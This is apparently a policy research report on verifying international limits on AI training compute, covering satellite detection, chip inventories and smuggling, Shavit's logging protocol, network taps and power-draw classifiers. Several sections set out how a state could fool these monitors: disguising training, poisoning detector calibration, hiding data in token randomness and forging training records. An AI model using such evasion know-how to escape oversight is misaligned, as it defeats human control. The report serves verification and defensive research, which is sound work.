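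At Omaha's projected efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. A 10-megawatt site with Huawei's current chips would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents and would take 20 months for the same run. Both sites would need about the same amount of cooling. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia says its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as the previous generation.

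Satellite detection depends on heat. If analysts can always find sites above 10 megawatts and never smaller ones, the amount of compute they can miss will grow with each generation of chips. It is therefore misleading to give the limit of satellite detection as a fixed number of H100-equivalents, as Koopmanschap and Barten do. An owner could also install newer chips in an existing building without any change that a satellite would be sure to detect. To keep the estimate current, the verifier would have to know which chips the owner had been able to buy.

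### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger is an example of what outsiders can learn without access. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI reached its estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so the analysts concluded that they probably don't house powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment. The analysts estimated from the number and size of the cooling units that the four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.

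They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running by August 2026. Epoch AI estimates their power use at 170 megawatts, a figure that also accounts for a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for server racks in the area.

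No image showed which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's sales that the site held about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. The 90 percent confidence interval for the site's computing power is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The site would need 80 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the bottom of that range and about 20 days at the top.

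The power estimates are probably more reliable than the chip estimates. At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with other evidence, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. The estimates can still be badly wrong if the analysts misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

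However, Horinger was built openly. Construction began with an official ceremony, Huawei published information about the servers, and a local government announced that one of the buildings was complete. The case shows that analysts can measure a known site to within a factor of about two, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would find an unknown one.

Finding a site often starts with a tip. Epoch AI learned from press reports that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at another Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes satellite images are enough on their own. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, its analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

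### How much of the world's compute outsiders can locate

When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located data centers that held 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put the share at 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI now counts 99 sites in its database, with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

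Epoch AI, a small research group that relies mainly on public information, has located almost half of the world's compute. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. A government with its own satellites and spies could presumably find more.

But coverage is much thinner in China. Globaïa's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in the September database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's Chinese figures as lower bounds for the same reason. An American verifier would therefore have little public information about China, the country it would most want to check.

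Sales records cover more chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database doesn't record where the chips are, and its figures rely on the date a manufacturer delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for someone else.

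Koopmanschap and Barten use these figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which would be the most anyone could hide. This is more reassuring about unknown buyers than about governments. A state could order a well-known company to move some of its chips to a secret site, and sales records would still list them under the company's name. Inspectors would have to visit the company and count its chips to catch this.

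Counting chips has already revealed a gap at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The count did not show where the other 50,000 or so were.

People who work on a secret site could tell inspectors things that satellites and sales records don't show, such as its purpose. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers. A large site is more likely to be exposed this way than a small one because it needs more builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk. A treaty could rely less on whistleblowers in countries where telling a foreign inspectorate about a secret government project would be very dangerous.

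### When a state tries to hide

The estimates above mostly assume that the owner hasn't tried to hide anything. A government trying to hide a site could weaken any single sign of it, though weakening all of them at once would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they don't rule it out. They give no probabilities, and they say that they didn't study deliberate concealment thoroughly and that its potential is very uncertain.

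A site of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, or a run as large as Grok 4's in about five months. At Epoch AI's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost nearly $4 billion, which a major power could afford. It would have only a fifteenth of the compute at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now puts at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. (Horinger therefore has about 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, not the 7 percent Epoch AI published in November.) If a treaty stopped all declared frontier training, one hidden site of this size might put its owner in the lead. If the treaty only required states to announce large runs, the site would matter less, because rivals could lawfully keep training larger models.

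The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods. This fits Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, since a disguised building may still draw a suspicious amount of power, and chips missing from a company's records would give inspectors reason to look for the building.

### The opening inventory

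An agreement would probably begin with each government declaring the chips in its country. The verifier would then compare the declaration with its own estimate. For China, that estimate would have to include smuggled chips and chips made by Chinese companies, and both numbers are uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted or went missing. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. To estimate the total, the analysts had to guess what share of smuggling had come to light, and they considered anything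 from 10 to 80 percent plausible. They combined the result with a second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and the volume each one handled.

Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that its count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

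The gap between the low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for nine simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. If China declared 300,000 smuggled chips, the United States could not tell from these estimates whether the declaration was complete or omitted most of the smuggled chips. The Chinese government may not know the number either. Many of the chips passed through small dealers, and companies that bought them may be reluctant to admit it if they still hope to trade with American suppliers.

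Domestic production is easier to estimate, but it also involves foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Many of the earlier chips contain processors from TSMC. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei obtained about 3 million of these processors through a Chinese proxy company despite export controls, enough for the equivalent of roughly a million H100s. Huawei also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory from abroad. Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei will use up this stockpile in 2026, but inspectors who counted only finished chips would miss any parts still in storage.

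The 2026 figure also shows a weakness in the plan to count AI chips by counting memory. Huawei's output this year includes 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips, about half the total, which probably don't use high-bandwidth memory. Huawei seems to have designed the chip around a slower, more widely available memory because it couldn't get enough of the high-bandwidth kind. Inspectors who tracked only high-bandwidth memory would therefore miss about half the chips made by China's largest AI chip designer, so they would also have to count processors at Chinese factories.

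Taking an inventory of AI chips gets harder the longer governments wait. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Chips smuggled before 2026 will become a smaller share of the total, but any the verifier hasn't found will still work.

China would also have to check the United States, which has much more AI compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If the American share of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents counted earlier is similar, a 5 percent error in the American inventory would be about 700,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the central estimate of all the compute smuggled into China.

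## Whether inspectors can tell what declared chips are doing

A declared data center is hard to inspect for much the same reason as a drone, because the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work depending on their software. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data.

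But the resemblance is only partial. A drone needs only a few seconds of autonomy to kill someone, while a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about two days even with every chip at Colossus 2. A data center also stays in one place, so inspectors can leave instruments there that would keep recording if the owner loaded new software after a visit.

The most useful difference from autonomous weapons is that a verifier with the code, the data and a starting point can repeat part of a training run and check whether the result matches the record. Nobody can repeat an attack to find out whether a person ordered it, which is why Gubrud and Altmann's hashes can't show that a record was genuine. Developers would not want to hand over their code and data, so most of the designs below try to let the verifier check the work without seeing it.

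### Shavit's protocol

Much of the later research builds on Shavit's proposal, which works as follows.

1. Governments track AI chips from the factory and keep a directory of who owns each one.
2. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the model parameters in its memory. The owner stores this snapshot. The firmware computes a hash of it, which stays on the chip or goes to a server the verifier trusts.
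3. The developer keeps a record of every training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model at intervals along the way. The verifier receives only hashes of this record.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building can send the chips to a neutral site.
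5. For each hash the inspectors find, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to that snapshot. On a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, the verifier re-runs a few stretches of the training. Each stretch starts at one checkpoint and should end very close to the next.
6. Programs on the same cluster check whether the run obeyed the rule, for example by adding up its total compute. Only the answer leaves the cluster.

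The snapshots must be taken at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in a permitted model before each one. One chip holds only part of a large model, but that part still contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on the whole history of the run. Inventing a different history that ends in the same numbers should therefore be very hard.

Nobody has proved that training records are hard enough to forge. Small hardware variations make two runs of the same training gradually diverge, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match, which a forger could exploit. Shavit adapted the re-running step from proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for showing who had trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to fool the original method. A government hiding a forbidden run would be a more dangerous forger than the ones Jia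 and colleagues had in mind, since it would know the true record and might be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the run itself.

Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random values that a known program generates, which would stop a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones. Shavit also suggests requiring the developer to submit a hash of the training data before starting. This second requirement is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts at a task supply much of the data. Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of frontier training since 2023.

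The protocol also would not cover every chip. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs. Some AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish that work from training. Until someone finds one, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would apply only to the rest.

### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can get by with checking a small share of the work because a large run leaves traces in many places. Suppose that a fraction f of the logged work is undeclared, meaning that no honest training record accounts for it. One random check misses it with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore

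1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over 100 days would take up about 2 percent of the work at a site the size of Colossus 2. Checking 50 records at random would catch it with a probability of 64 percent, checking 150 with 95 percent and checking 300 with 99.8 percent, regardless of the total number of records.

This calculation assumes that the log covers all the work, since a chip that trained without logging anything adds nothing to f. It also assumes that the owner committed to the records before learning which ones the verifier would choose, and that a check always detects an undeclared item. If a check detected undeclared items only half the time, the verifier would need about twice as many checks. Finally, it assumes that honest records always pass. If one in a thousand failed because of a hardware fault, 150 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 14 percent of the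 time.

Shavit applies the same reasoning to chips. If an owner of 100,000 H100s spreads a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP over a year, the run needs about 4 percent of the chips, working at full speed. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of those chips will log at least one in any 30-day period. Each inspection then has a 3.8 percent chance of finding evidence of the run. About 60 inspections a year give a 90 percent chance of catching it, and smaller runs require far more inspections.

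| Size of the forbidden run | Chips to inspect each year, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 |

The same formula gives about 7,600 inspections a year, or one chip in thirteen, at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Shavit estimates that the world would need about 232,000 inspections a year to catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

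### Network taps

Most chips now in use have no logging firmware, so several newer designs put the monitoring outside the chip. One option is a network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. It computes hashes of everything that goes in or out and sends them to the verifier, while the owner keeps the data. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers rerun the work to check that the declared model produces those outputs. Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes follow a similar plan, but without rerunning the work.

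By the formula above, 3,200 such checks would catch misreporting of 0.1 percent of the records with a probability of 96 percent.

The design is meant to avoid needing a processor that both governments trust. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of whatever goes to the verifier, so the owner can confirm that it contains only hashes. The device overwrites the technical labels on each data packet with random numbers so that the owner can't hide messages in them. Each side contributes a number and commits to it before seeing the other's, so neither controls the result. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the owner can't send messages through their timing.

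A tap at the boundary is meant to make it infeasible to get the results of forbidden training out through the cable, but it doesn't show that no such training took place inside. It would be a serious obstacle for a company that wanted to sell a forbidden model, but less of one for a government content to use the model inside the same building.

Some information could still get out through the tap. AI models generate text partly at random, and a repeated run may not match the original exactly, so an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the owner could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for that purpose in 2026.

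When Cankaya and colleagues published their design in June 2026, they had tested parts of it only in a slow software simulation. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes plans for small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts.

Taps can also go on the cables between chips, as Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. They would observe training more directly there, because chips in a training run constantly exchange results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such taps among six largely independent layers of verification. But it lists confirming from this traffic that a cluster did only the work its owner declared as an unsolved problem. Computers would also have to analyse the traffic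 confidentially because it is so sensitive.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes the simpler option of restricting the connections between chips. Running a model generally needs much less communication between chips than training one, so inspectors could require slow connections between chips that the owner had set aside for inference, while learning almost nothing else about them. The restriction would be of little use if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

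### Functions built into the chip

Shavit's logging firmware is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or attached to a chip that reports or restricts how the chip is used. Nvidia's H100 already has a related feature, a trusted execution environment. This protected area is designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what is inside, and it can sign a statement about which software it is running. If the signature is sound, a verifier learns what code ran without seeing the data.

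Ansari considers the H100's version the most relevant available for AI governance because it is on the AI chip itself, but finds that using it to verify workloads still requires research and development. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing proprietary models, applies the idea to re-running training. In its scheme, the protected area loads one recorded block of training, checks the hashes, repeats the calculations and accepts the block if the results match within a set tolerance.

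Another approach tests what is in a chip's memory. The owner has to keep a block of data there, and the verifier asks at random times for a calculation that uses it. If the owner has moved the block elsewhere, for example to make room for a hidden model, the answer takes measurably longer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a working implementation. The test reveals nothing about the owner's models, but it runs on a chip the owner controls.

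### Reading the power supply

A sensor on the power cable avoids that weakness because the verifier can own it and the chip owner's software can't change its readings. Training and inference draw power differently. Inference only runs calculations forwards through the model, while training also runs them backwards and then updates the parameters. During the update, memory can't supply data fast enough to keep the chip fully busy, so the chip's power use briefly drops.

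In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

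The researchers then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned from the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training. The fourth made small updates to a limited set of parameters and ran ordinary inference between them, and the classifier caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent.

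In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on declared work. It raised an alarm at anything else, so the verifier did not have to guess how the owner might cheat. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. When Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training within ordinary inference, the detector caught them all, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

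The weak point is the recording of honest work that the detector learns from, because inspectors have to make it on the owner's chips. In Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of calibration recordings made the detector miss the best-disguised run. The detector showed no sign of a fault and still flagged ordinary training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to make sure that the owner was not training anything while they made the recording.

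Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The declared work was also simple. When Kimpson left out of it the part of inference in which the model reads its prompt, the detector flagged all such activity as suspicious. A cloud company runs many kinds of work and would have to declare each one. If a million chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 100,000 an hour. They would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands going off at once, which a large training run would cause.

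One power meter for a whole building would be cheaper. Training repeats the same steps in a steady rhythm, which can show up in the building's power draw, while requests from many customers arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines this idea, but only with simulated power readings, and notes that a building's power equipment might filter out the rhythm.

A power meter is much worse at showing how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the fact that the energy needed for one operation varies with the numbers involved, their precision and the chip's settings, all of which the owner controls. The owner can do the declared work as cheaply as possible, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work:

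hidden operations ≤ [(e_high − e_low) × declared operations + uncertain overhead] ÷ e_hidden

Here e_high and e_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, e_hidden is the least energy a hidden one could use, and the overhead covers things like idle power. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Based on measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The limit can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. The researchers constructed a schedule that matched the expected energy use while hiding work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity. If the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9 percent.

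If the same percentage held at Colossus 2, a very large site, its owner could in principle complete a hidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. Power readings are therefore more useful for showing that training is taking place than for measuring how much.

### A data center that both sides trust

Most of these designs need a place to examine the owner's original data. Shavit's trusted cluster would be one, and Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a data center that both governments have verified. The principle, as Lawfare describes it, is that one side runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees the result with assurance that the right code and data were used.

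The facility could be much smaller than the sites it checked. Re-running a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would occupy about 29 H100s for 100 days. But the facility would need hardware that could closely reproduce the original calculations, and Shavit expects it to be difficult to keep such clusters compatible with the developers' own. It would also hold several companies' models and training data at once, so a breach would be very damaging. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed building small trusted clusters as work still to be done, and the demonstrations that Cankaya describes would include such clusters.

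Cryptography might eventually make some of this unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step of a training run used the declared data and parameters, and that can combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Because the proofs take a lot of computation, researchers have started with fine-tuning methods that change only a small add-on to a model. Even a perfect proof would cover only the declared run, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

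### How little a check needs to disclose

Recent experiments suggest that a verifier can recognise training from very little information. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used only readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power and temperature, without access to a model's parameters, data or settings. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate across nine types of chip, but detection fell to about 43 percent when training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. The chip owner's software supplies these readings, so the owner could falsify them.

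Gargiulo and Kulp found that they could keep only one in every 256 of their measurements with little loss of accuracy. Kimpson reduced each five-second recording to 25 numbers, none of which depended on how much current the chip drew. A sealed device could in principle do these calculations and report to the verifier only whether there was an alarm.

That would be much safer for the owner than handing over the recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical emissions to work out a model's structure and even its parameters. Their experiments and Kimpson's show that a check can work with little data, but they did not measure what a hostile government could learn from the reduced readings, or from months of alarms combined with other intelligence.

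### Tampering by states and the case for guards

Harack and colleagues rated rules on data-center computing unverifiable in 2025 but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Verification would mainly require the jointly verified data center and simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centers. They made the task harder by assuming that developers could split training across many sites with little loss, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

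The forecast depends on someone making the effort. Since the forecast, researchers have produced detailed designs and promising tests on single chips, but in July 2026 leading figures from the AI industry were still asking the US government to support this kind of work. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful and have plausible answers to every difficulty they identified. But they expect states could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until there is substantial further progress.

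A government can cheat much more capably than a company. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. A state might also alter chips during design or manufacture, and it could practise its attacks in secret on copies of the monitoring equipment until they worked reliably. Ilhan and colleagues concluded in a 2026 survey, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, that no single technique for checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

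One reply is to guard the equipment rather than rely on tamper-proof chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working draft published in June 2026, assumes that a government will trust only chips made in its own country. Each side would therefore supply its own processors for the checks it relied on, and the sides would compare results. Guards and cameras would record who entered the data center and what they touched. Sensors would watch for radio or sound signals that might carry data out, and inspectors would examine randomly chosen parts. Cankaya wants a system that could be installed in existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 percent.

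Cankaya also argues that a state trying to cheat has a harder task than a hacker, who can fail many times. The state has to get past every layer of monitoring on every attempt, and one failure could expose it. However, a mismatch may come from a software fault, so the two governments would need an agreed way to investigate it. Otherwise, a cheating state could dismiss each discovery as a malfunction.

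Guards can make up for immature seals and untrusted chips, but they can't see what a chip is calculating. The verifier would still need working taps or sensors and a reliable way to re-run the calculations, and nobody has demonstrated these together at a full-size data center. Guards also make access politically harder to accept, because they would have to be inside the building, next to the machines, whereas the American inspectors at Votkinsk stood at the factory gates.

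## Whether better algorithms make a compute limit obsolete

With better algorithms, a government could declare all its chips, pass every inspection, stay below the compute threshold and still train a model that the threshold was meant to prevent. DeepSeek-V3, for example, did better than GPT-4 on most standard tests with about a seventh of the training compute. If governments had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's level of capability and had set the limit at its training compute, DeepSeek could have passed that level by the end of 2024 while staying far below the limit.

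Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. As it rises, developers can train more capable models every year within a fixed compute limit, and inspectors would correctly report no violations. How soon the limit becomes useless depends on how fast efficiency improves.

### How researchers measure the rate

Researchers define the rate by comparing an old training method with a new one. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given level of performance and the new one needs only C ÷ f, the efficiency gain is f. Developers rarely train a large model with both methods to measure this gain, so most estimates come from existing models. Epoch AI, for example, uses the trend in capability scores and data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software.

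The best-known estimate is by Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about 22,000, halving roughly every eight months. Their data end before developers began releasing reasoning models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a newer estimate. Its approach amounts to the equation

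capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With the values for Meta's LLaMA models, k = 0.18 and Δb = 0.30, the factor is about 5 a year. With those for LLaMA 2 it is about 4. The 95 percent confidence intervals are very wide, from 2 to 10 in one case and from 1 to 10 in the other, and a factor of 1 would mean no progress at all. The result also depends heavily on k. If compute helps less than the researchers think, software must have done more of the work.

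These estimates usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by removing recent improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the modern type of language model, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch to Transformers from an older kind of network called an LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, far less than the estimated 22,000 times.

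They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold. Combined with the other improvements, this makes total progress since 2012 about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At very small scales, total progress over the same period might have been only 20-fold.

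The extrapolation is long, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. But if it holds, a hidden site with a few hundred chips will gain less from a new method than Colossus 2 will. It is hard to say how much less, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to runs of about 10²² FLOP, and treaty limits mostly concern runs a hundred to ten thousand times larger.

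### What happens to a fixed limit

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. A 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, holds roughly 10,000 H100s and can supply 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls below what that site can supply after about a year. After four years it has halved six times, to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 450 H100s can supply in 100 days.

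At the newer rate of fivefold a year, the site could train the model after eight months, and after four years the developer would need only 46 chips. The table also includes the lower rate from Gundlach and colleagues and the top of the newer estimate's confidence interval.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10 MW site could do it in 100 days | FLOP needed after four years | H100s for 100 days |
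|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 17 months | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,500 |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 12 months | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 450 |
| 5-fold | 8 months | 1.6 × 10²³ | 46 |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 10²² | 3 |

These rates are averages over many models, and nobody knows whether the computing needed for a particular capability can shrink as far as the bottom rows suggest. If better algorithms bring smaller gains at small scales, the decline should slow as the runs get smaller. Newer chips have the opposite effect, because they fit more computing into the same 10 megawatts.

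At any of these rates except possibly the lowest, satellites would be a reliable safeguard against a forbidden run for no more than about a year. A register of chips would work for longer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets owners keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which can supply about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. That would be enough to reach the example's capability after six years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found, or after a little under four years at the newer rate.

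Algorithmic progress could also speed up. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through the work of AI systems.

### Small models that learn from large ones

A developer can train a model with much less compute by copying what an existing model has learned. In distillation, a small "student" model trains on the output of a large "teacher". If that output includes the teacher's reasoning, the student can imitate worked solutions, which are much more useful for training than most internet text.

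DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025. It took several small models that other companies had published and trained them further on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own reasoning model, R1. The student with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and programming. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, this training took

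6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Sixteen H100s could do that in three days, and a cluster of that size is well below the threshold at which the draft treaty would require permission. The figure leaves out the far larger amount of compute that went into the teacher and into the student's original training. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but inspectors would then have to find out where the training data came from.

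Estimates of algorithmic progress may miss distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its calculation because it focuses on the compute used in the final training run. That makes sense for measuring how good the methods are, but a verifier would also want to know how little compute a state needs when it can train on answers from someone else's model.

Distillation needs a teacher model, and the student model usually remains weaker than its teacher. Distillation is therefore a greater threat to an agreement meant to stop a capability from spreading than to one meant to stop anyone from developing it. If a treaty stopped all frontier training, distillation could still spread the capabilities of the best existing models, but it would be a poor way to surpass them.

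### Compute spent on answers

Reasoning models get some of their ability from the compute they use while answering, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the main stage of training. On a measure of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining.

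According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that switching to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models became much more expensive to run. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed the speedup to reasoning models.

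A well-drafted training limit would cover part of this, because the FLOP used for reinforcement learning can count towards the training total. The compute used to answer questions is harder to include. A model with a trillion parameters that reasons for a million tokens about one problem uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which takes one H100 about an hour and a half at the speed assumed for training. A declared site with 100,000 H100s could in principle work on more than 1.5 million such problems a day without training anything.

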